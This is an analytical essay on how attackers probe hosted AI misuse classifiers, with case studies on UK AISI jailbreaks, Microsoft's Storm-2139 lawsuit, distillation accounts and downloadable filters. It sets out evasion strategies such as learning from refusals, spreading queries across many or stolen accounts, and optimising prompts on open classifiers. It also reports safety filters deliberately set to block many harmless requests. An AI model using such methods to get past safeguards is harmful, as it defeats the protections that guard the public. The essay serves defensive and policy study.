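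A capable attacker's attempts aren't independent, though, because the attacker can use each verdict to choose the next query. Research on the number of queries attacks need shows how much this helps, and a program can keep doing it long after a person has given up. The number of hours is therefore a poor measure of the filter's strength unless one knows what the testers did in that time. Anthropic's testers averaged 114 attempts an hour against the final version.

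Another footnote in Cunningham and colleagues' paper shows how much the results depended on the tester. In the paid programme, 569,000 attempts produced no single method that got all eight answers from the version with two classifiers in sequence. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that version, but they needed automated tools and substantial effort.

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also uses automated attacks to look for weaknesses. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's red team got hacking tips from the newest version of OpenAI's ChatGPT in about six hours. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported defeating Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's filter for GPT-5 using only their yes-or-no verdicts. This took several hundred thousand queries,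 which cost a few hundred dollars, on accounts exempt from bans. The paper recommended monitoring for patterns across many requests.

Government testers can have advantages that ordinary attackers lack. When UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, let it read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and switched off some enforcement.

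The developers reply that the filter is meant to stop less skilled attackers with small budgets. UK AISI accepts that Anthropic designed its classifiers to stop such attackers, and says its own attack took months of research and development. Anthropic's threshold for stronger protection refers to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. A filter that stops them is valuable even if a government laboratory can get past it.

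The weak point in this reply is that beginners might be able to buy a jailbreak instead of finding one themselves, much as malware authors buy disguises from crypter services. Anthropic thinks it unlikely that a would-be weapon maker would get one this way, because every other buyer would have to keep the method secret. Any of them could instead report it to Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Shared crypter stubs are similarly vulnerable to exposure by any one buyer.

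As of February 2026, Anthropic knew of no public universal jailbreak for these classifiers. The contractors it pays to search the dark web hadn't found a private one either, but Anthropic concedes that they may not have gotten into the right forums.

### A hosted filter and an engine on the attacker's machine

Outsiders can't test Claude's classifiers in private, the way malware authors can test an antivirus product on their own computers. Every attempt goes to the hosted system, and the probe depends on the model's internal activations, which outsiders don't receive. Even training an imitation model would require queries to that system.

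Still, receiving the queries helps the operator only if somebody examines them. In May 2025 Anthropic planned to search past conversations for jailbreaks, using classifiers that could be more accurate because they didn't have to run in real time. By February 2026 it had lowered the priority of this work because the results weren't useful enough to act on.

Privacy terms can also reduce what the operator keeps. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that eligible customers could use its Claude Fable 5.1 model with no data retention. A planned system for businesses will store their data in cloud accounts they control, and Anthropic says it will still be state-of-the-art at preventing misuse. The arrangement partly resembles the secrecy that CAV services sell, although here the developer decides who is eligible.

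Anthropic's bug bounty is closer to VirusTotal's original arrangement. Approved hackers get free access to a guarded model, and in return Anthropic can watch their attempts and use those attempts for training. On average, more than 100 people a month have taken part since May 2025. As with VirusTotal, most of what the programme reveals comes from people who don't mind being watched.

Antivirus engines and misuse classifiers both usually give an attacker only a yes-or-no verdict. When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, the system notifies the user and sends the request to a weaker model. Honest users need to know why a different model is answering, but the notice also reveals the verdict to attackers. Unlike a CAV scan, a hosted filter doesn't show a count of flags that an attacker can try to reduce.

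An evasive prompt is also harder to get right than a crypted file, which works normally once it has unpacked itself. The prompt has to leave the model able to understand the request and answer it correctly. Cunningham and colleagues measured how jailbreaks affected accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a four-option multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% right, but it got 49% and 32.3% under two jailbreaks of the scattering and disguising kind. Guessing would have scored about 25%.

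The researchers worry about the size of that gap because it suggests that attackers could find methods that do less damage. A more capable model might also remain useful to a beginner even after the same drop in score.

Checks on the victim's computer can still catch malware that passed a scan before release, but once an attacker has read a harmful answer from an AI model, the operator can only try to prevent the next one.

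The hosted filter is easier to update than antivirus software. An antivirus vendor has to deliver new signatures to customers' computers, and some customers install them late, while Anthropic can replace a classifier for everyone at once. Because Amazon and Google also offer Claude through their clouds, Anthropic has to keep several copies consistent. It regularly sends identical test prompts to each service and checks that they block the same content.

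### Retraining after a bypass

Delivering a new classifier may be quick, but Anthropic has to develop it first. In May 2025 the company expected a highly effective public jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. By February 2026 it knew of no such day in more than six months. But the jailbreaks it had learned about privately took longer to fix than it had hoped, and it was still working on the latest.

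The clearest public example of retraining comes from June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Fable 5 on 9 June with classifiers that also blocked help with hacking. Researchers at Amazon got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

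Anthropic had trained a new classifier by 30 June. It doesn't say exactly when the classifier was ready, so the work took at most 18 days. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) confirms that the restrictions ended after about three weeks. Users couldn't exploit the bypass in the meantime because the models were offline. An antivirus vendor can't similarly withdraw an engine from an attacker who already has a copy.

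Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known method, much as a new signature covers malware the antivirus vendor has already seen, and Anthropic gives no comparable figure for variations on it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, tried both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That assessment doesn't show how much the retraining improved them.

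The bypass may not have been very dangerous. Anthropic found that every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Willison (2026) quotes an article in The Atlantic in which the security expert Katie Moussouris described the behaviour as "the model working as intended" for cyberdefence.

Fable 5 had blocked this behaviour because Anthropic deliberately set its classifiers to flag many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. With this margin, a small bypass may unblock only those requests, while dangerous ones stay blocked. At launch, Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would frustrate some users. The retrained classifier flagged even more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

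Retraining can also make a filter less strict. Fable 5 originally blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how, over several weeks, the company rewrote the constitution to allow more harmless uses, updated the training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the system sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally flagged harmful and ambiguous research, but the announcement doesn't report how well the classifier withstood attackers.

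Since the June episode, Anthropic has been drafting a scale with other companies for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first. Anthropic's proposal scores how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much human effort it takes to use and how easily others could learn it. A method that needs skilled prompting and many retries gets a low score on the effort criterion because it is hard to use. That makes sense when people type prompts by hand, but a program can run the retries with little human effort.

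### Newer models in late 2026

Anthropic widened the safety margin again for Fable 5.1 in September 2026. In the system card, a document that describes a model's tests and safeguards, the company explains that the model is better at hacking and that it is still working on the classifiers' robustness and false alarms. But it also reports that its newest cybersecurity safeguards block 60% fewer harmless requests. Part of this drop comes from a rule change, because Fable 5.1 may now look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, though it may not develop exploits. Finding vulnerabilities was most of what the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do in June.

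Anthropic apparently now uses the two-stage design for cybersecurity as well as weapons. According to the security company NeuralTrust, Claude Opus 5's cybersecurity filter uses a probe on the model's activations as its first stage. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 in September, and gave Sonnet 5.5 the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Opus 5.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, also from September, has several layers of protection too: OpenAI trains the model to refuse, screens its traffic with classifiers and looks for misuse afterwards. Since GPT-5.6, some of the classifiers that detect hacking have worked on activations, as Anthropic's probe does. In OpenAI's own tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each try had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals, an attacker would still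 need only about 12 tries on average, so the other layers have to block or detect the requests that the model doesn't refuse.

In addition to using human testers, OpenAI checked Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and then attacked it with OpenAI's latest automated tools, according to the system card. OpenAI also says Astra handles difficult requests from real users and red-teamers more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, while refusing fewer harmless ones. These are the company's own measurements, and they don't show how many queries a determined attacker would need to jailbreak Astra.

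OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of ambiguous requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. An attacker whose probing gets them flagged may therefore face a stricter boundary than the one their earlier queries had begun to reveal.

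## Storm-2139: stolen access to AI models and defences at the level of accounts

A company that hosts its own misuse classifier can record which account sent each request, but the person using the account may not be its owner. In late July 2024 Microsoft noticed that someone was using customers' API keys to make forbidden images through Azure OpenAI Service, which gives Microsoft's customers access to OpenAI's models. An API key is a string of characters that a customer's software sends with each request to identify the account. Microsoft says that a group it calls Storm-2139 had stolen the keys and was reselling the access.

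Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed the following February, names four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The complaint gives only Microsoft's side, and its claims have not been tested at trial.

### What Microsoft alleges

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several levels of service and price; and users, who made the images. Many were sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. According to the complaint, the group made thousands of harmful images, but Microsoft left the images and prompts out of its filings.

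The complaint describes two pieces of software. One, called de3u, gave users a simple form for requesting images from OpenAI's DALL·E model. The other was a relay that passed each request to Microsoft with a stolen key and sent the result back. Users therefore didn't need an Azure account or programming skills.

Microsoft's two accounts differ on how the group got the keys. The public statement says the group collected exposed credentials from public sources, which can happen when a developer leaves a key in published code. The complaint says the precise method is unknown for at least some of the keys, and that at least one defendant had a history on a site that trades in stolen data. Other companies' customers were apparently affected too, because the defendant in Hong Kong allegedly ran a version of the relay with what appear to be stolen Google keys.

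The size of the business is unclear, as neither document gives prices or revenue. After the lawsuit became public, someone emailed Microsoft's lawyers about a relay with more than 3,500 users. Microsoft thinks several such emails came from members of the group trying to blame one another, so the figure is weak evidence.

### Learning from refusals

The complaint alleges that de3u detected and reported when Microsoft's service had rejected a prompt for violating its content policy. The tool also allegedly tried to stop the service from rewriting prompts, which Microsoft does by default to make DALL·E requests safer. Microsoft says that these features, together with access through the stolen keys, let the defendants "reverse engineer" ways around its filters.

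This part of the case most resembles the test-and-change loop that malware authors use. A user who learns that the filter rejected a prompt, rather than that the connection failed, knows to change the wording. But de3u probably needed to do little to detect a rejection. Microsoft says the service returns an error when it classifies a prompt as inappropriate, and marks the response when it has filtered part of the answer. Honest developers need the same information to make their programs work.

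The relay may have been more useful for probing than the form, because it logged the filter's results when no image came back. Its operators could in principle have compared failed requests from all their users, but the complaint doesn't state whether they did. It also doesn't state how many requests the filters rejected or how many attempts a typical evasion took, so it supports an allegation of probing but doesn't show how well the probing worked.

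### How far the business resembled a CAV service

Storm-2139 and a counter-antivirus (CAV) service like Scan4You both spared their customers technical work. One programmer's tool served many people, and resellers brought in more customers.

A CAV customer pays to learn whether antivirus engines detect a piece of malware and then uses it somewhere else, whereas Storm-2139's users wanted the image itself, which the model produced as soon as a prompt passed the filter. For most of them, the filter's verdict was probably just an obstacle.

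The secrecy was different too, because Microsoft received every request sent through the relay. Storm-2139 hid the user behind another customer's account, so the penalty for a flagged query falls first on the key's owner. The owner may receive a warning or lose access, while the attacker loses only the key.

The theft also makes Microsoft's case simpler than the prosecution of Ruslans Bondars over Scan4You, because private scans can have honest uses, while a key stolen from another company probably has none.

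### Orders without a judgment

The court granted Microsoft a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which allowed the company to seize a website the group used. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) dates the first public reports of the seizure to 10 January 2025. A plaintiff has to show it is likely to win to get such orders, but the judge doesn't decide when granting them whether the defendants did what the complaint alleges.

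In February 2025 Microsoft said it had also identified people in Illinois and Florida but was withholding their names to protect possible criminal investigations. It had dropped its claims against the person in Illinois but could bring them again. It was also preparing referrals to police in the United States and abroad.

A July 2026 version of Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* says the seizure cut off the group's revenue. It doesn't mention a judgment, an arrest or any measurement of what the users did next. No final judgment or related criminal charge appears to have become public by early October 2026.

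If the defendants never respond, the case may end without a trial, as an earlier Microsoft lawsuit against two unidentified defendants did in the same court. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order* (2021) granted Microsoft a default judgment and a permanent injunction. In a default judgment, the court generally accepts the complaint's factual claims because nobody has contested them. A similar result here would help Microsoft seize more of the group's websites, but the court wouldn't have heard evidence from both sides.

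Even if Microsoft won at trial, the ruling might not settle whether getting around an AI filter is illegal. Microsoft's main claim, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is that the defendants entered its computers without authorization, and stolen keys are enough to support that. It also makes a broader claim under copyright law, that the defendants circumvented both the key system and the content filters that control access to its software. A court could accept the argument about keys without ruling on the one about filters. It would then still be unclear whether someone who gets around a filter from their own paid account has broken the law, though they would probably have broken Microsoft's terms.

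### What a host can learn from an account

Account-level monitoring means judging the pattern of many requests from one user or group, not each request alone. Microsoft describes four steps for Azure OpenAI Service:

1. Classifiers check prompts and answers for harmful content and rate its severity.
2. Other software looks at how often an account produces such content and how severe it is.
3. Authorised employees may read the flagged material and correct the classifiers' decision.
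4. If they confirm abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem before Microsoft suspends the account.

The second step matters most against probing. A novelist may trigger a filter once with a violent scene, but an account that triggers it 40 times in an hour, with small changes to the same request, looks much more like someone searching for a way through. The email in the fourth step can also help when a key is stolen, because the owner learns that somebody else is using it.

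To make this possible, Microsoft keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days. If an attacker spreads attempts over several months, the text of the early ones will be deleted before the later ones arrive, and the system can link them only if it keeps a record of the flags for longer.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which the overall pattern of requests probably revealed more than any single request. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic disrupted a group whose activity it considers consistent with public reports on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. The group used AI agents to monitor whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer flagged it. Criminals follow the same process with a crypter and a CAV service, but in this case Claude made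 the revisions.

Fixing a program that keeps failing a test is ordinary work for a coding assistant, but the request looks suspicious when the same user also asks for help registering phishing domains and sorting stolen mail. Anthropic doesn't say which signals led it to the group, or how long the group had used Claude before it was found, so the case shows that a host can find such users but not how quickly.

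OpenAI and Google also look for patterns of misuse. Microsoft's complaint quotes OpenAI's website, which describes "automated and human monitoring systems to guard against misuse" of DALL·E. In October 2025 OpenAI said that since February 2024 it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules. A month later, Google described an attacker linked to China who got a refusal from its Gemini model, then got help by claiming to be in a hacking competition. Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved. Both companies described selected cases, so their reports don't show what share of misuse the companies catch.

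### Bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans. The 2024 figures come from its February 2025 transparency page, and those for early 2025 come from the August edition. The campaign site No AI Lockout relays the late 2025 figures in *Public Data. Public Sources*.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
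| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |

Over these 18 months, Anthropic banned about 3.2 million accounts and reversed 4,200 bans, or roughly one in 770. The share of mistaken bans may be higher, because about 96% of the banned accounts produced no appeal. Some of their owners were surely guilty, and someone running thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal any of them. But an honest user may also give up and go to a competitor. Anthropic reversed about 3.4% of the bans that people did appeal.

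The totals don't separate people who tried to get past a safety filter from spammers or people in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. They also can't show whether bans deter probing, because a banned attacker who returns with a new account is counted twice.

### Identity checks, vetted access and quieter refusals

A ban is harder to get around if a replacement account requires proof of identity. In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring organisations to submit a government-issued identity document to use some of its advanced models through the API. One document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Under that rule, someone who lost an account every day would need about 90 documents to keep going, which are much harder to get than 90 email addresses.

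An identity check doesn't stop somebody with a stolen key, because the key's owner has already passed it. Anthropic reports that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took AI keys from several victims' software suppliers. An attacker used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. To stop such use, the host has to notice activity that is unusual for the account's owner, or the owner has to replace the key. Microsoft advises customers to replace keys regularly and, for important systems, to use a sign-in method that doesn't depend on a fixed key.

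Vetted access lets a host keep strict filters for most people while loosening them for customers whose work needs it. Microsoft gives full control over the content filters only to approved customers. Customers with confidential data can also apply to change the abuse monitoring, and if they are allowed to turn it off, Microsoft doesn't store their prompts or answers. A hospital might reasonably want this, but a thief with the hospital's key could then probe the filters without leaving the usual record. It's unclear from the complaint whether any of the stolen keys came from such a customer.

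A host can also reveal less when it refuses, by using the same message for a filter's flag, the model's own refusal and a technical fault. The attacker would still see that no image arrived, but wouldn't know why or what to change. This would have made de3u's reports less useful, though it would also prevent honest developers from telling a broken program from a forbidden prompt.

With text, the host can also return a less useful answer without announcing it. The attacker may then waste time on a failed attempt, but so may a student whose harmless question was flagged by mistake, and the student has less reason to suspect the answer. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says the company is developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful to rival developers who copy it, without making them worse for legitimate customers, but gives no results.

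### Twenty thousand accounts at once

That February 2026 announcement is also the best public evidence on how attackers spread their requests across accounts. Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The alleged purpose was distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. These are Anthropic's own conclusions, though it says it is highly confident about who was responsible.

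The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which might not look unusual for a busy programmer. Companies that resell access to Claude ran many of the accounts. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 at the same time and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it.

Most requests from these accounts were for help with coding and reasoning, not for forbidden answers, so the case doesn't show that anyone got past a misuse classifier this way. But it does show that an attacker can get large numbers of accounts. The UK AI Security Institute's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers took several hundred thousand queries. If an attacker needed 300,000, a network of 20,000 accounts could send 15 from each. The image defence that Chen and colleagues tested compares each query with 50 earlier ones from the same account,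 so it would never have enough queries to compare.

Bulk accounts can also be cheap. Microsoft says that Storm-1152, a group in Vietnam whose infrastructure it seized in 2023, created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts and earned millions of dollars. That is cents per account, though the group may not have sold them all. An account with paid access to an advanced AI model should cost more, but a ban is a weak penalty if a replacement costs well under the $5 assumed in the earlier examples. Microsoft says the seizure reduced fraudulent sign-ups by about 60%, so seizures can reduce the supply of accounts even if they don't end it.

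The host can respond by linking the accounts to one another. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. It also compared IP addresses and other technical details, and heard from other companies that had seen the same activity. One prompt asking for careful data analysis is not suspicious, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts are easy to recognise as one project.

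Linking accounts worked here partly because the operation was so large. Someone who needs only a few thousand queries leaves a fainter pattern, especially if they use separate payment cards and space the queries out. Anthropic says Moonshot's accounts were harder to link because they were of several types. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but that campaign accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, and Anthropic doesn't say in its announcement how many had taken place before it noticed.

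### The cost to privacy

The same methods also reveal a lot about people who have done nothing wrong. To link accounts, a company has to keep data on payments, internet addresses and timing, and compare it across all its customers. Anthropic says it traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. A company that can identify a rival's employees from their requests could presumably identify a journalist or a dissident too.

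Microsoft limits the intrusion by letting reviewers see only flagged material, and only after a manager has approved the access. Reviewers for customers in the European Economic Area are also located there. These rules reduce casual reading by employees, but the text is still stored, and a court or a hacker might obtain it. Letting customers opt out of storage protects them better but weakens the defence against probing, and this trade-off seems unavoidable.

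### Researchers who look like attackers

An honest safety researcher may send hundreds of forbidden requests, vary the wording after each refusal and keep a record of what works. To the host, this can look exactly like an attack, so good monitoring should flag the researcher.

A bug bounty deals with this by having the company approve testers and say what they may test beforehand, so they don't have to guess whether their next attempt will end in a ban. The company pays for weaknesses that testers report privately. Anthropic's bounty for universal jailbreaks works this way.

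Bounties suit researchers who want to find weaknesses the company has already decided to look for. They are less suitable for someone who wants to compare several companies' filters, study a harm outside the bounty's scope or publish an unwelcome result. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed a broader exemption called a safe harbour. AI companies would promise not to sue people for good-faith safety research and to protect their accounts from being suspended for it. The second promise may matter more day to day, since a company can suspend an account immediately without going to court.

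American copyright law gives researchers little extra protection. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research on generative AI. It reasoned that researchers' main difficulty was the companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change. But in its complaint, Microsoft uses the same part of copyright law against people who got around its filters. If a court accepted this argument, researchers could face legal risk as well as practical obstacles, even though most of them use their own accounts and don't make abusive images.

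Any exemption will also attract people who want to misuse it. Anthropic named education accounts, start-up accounts and security research programmes among the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts, and it tightened verification for all three. The attacker who deceived Gemini used a similar pretext. Even a record of bounty payments doesn't prove that someone is honest. Anthropic describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected legitimate bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies he was attacking.

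The most defensible exemption would therefore spare researchers automatic punishment but keep monitoring them. A researcher could register, agree to limits and keep working after many flags, while the host recorded the requests and could step in if the kind of request changed. This would exclude researchers who don't trust the host with their identity or unfinished work, and a classifier they can run themselves is much better for them.

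### Classifiers that anyone can download

Several companies publish safety classifiers that anyone can download and run on their own hardware. Meta released the first version of Llama Guard in 2023, Google released ShieldGemma in 2024, and OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025.

The maker then doesn't see the queries, so an attacker can test a million prompts without losing an account. The downloaded copy is also a fixed detector, because it stays the same even if the maker later publishes a better one. The attacker gets more than the verdicts a CAV service offers, because someone who has the model can read its internal scores and calculate which changes would lower them.

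If a website uses the published classifier unchanged, a prompt that passes on the attacker's own copy will also pass on the website. The website must then rely on its other defences, such as another filter or account-level monitoring. OpenAI's model offers some protection because each operator supplies its own written rules, which the attacker may not know. But the attacker can guess that most operators' rules on a topic such as weapons are similar.

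Such a prompt is much less certain to pass a different classifier on a company's own servers. The closest well-known evidence concerns chatbots' refusals. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used openly available models to construct strings of text that made those models answer forbidden requests, then tried the strings on hosted chatbots. The strings worked for about two-thirds of the requests on Google's PaLM 2, but only about 2% on Anthropic's Claude 2. They also worked well on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and the researchers suspected this was because one of their open models had been trained on ChatGPT's answers.

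That explanation suggests that attacks carry over best between systems with similar training. A company is therefore probably taking a greater risk if the classifier it publishes is similar to the one protecting its own service. Anthropic's first-stage check, which reads Claude's internal activations, differs a lot from a published model that reads only text. But Zou and colleagues tested chatbots, most of which have since been replaced, and there is little public evidence on how often evasions carry over to hosted misuse classifiers like Anthropic's.

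Even a low rate would help an attacker. Suppose 1% of ordinary attempts pass a hosted filter, but 10% of prompts prepared on a published classifier do. The attacker needs an average of 10 hosted attempts to get one through instead of 100, and collects nine flags instead of 99. At $5 a flag, the cost falls from $495 to $45. The host also has far fewer flagged requests from which to recognise an attack. If only 1% of the prepared prompts passed, the offline work would gain the attacker nothing.

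The main argument for publishing a classifier is that many operators can't build one. A school or a small company can use a published classifier to filter its chatbot's answers without sending users' conversations to an outside firm. Most of their users won't run an optimisation program to get round the filter, so it can stop plenty of ordinary abuse even if an expert could defeat it. Independent researchers can also measure false alarms and look for weaknesses without asking permission or risking a ban.

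A company that hosts its model can get these benefits by publishing one classifier for general use, while keeping a separately trained one on its own servers to guard the model's most dangerous capabilities. Each attempt to evade the private classifier then at least leaves a record.
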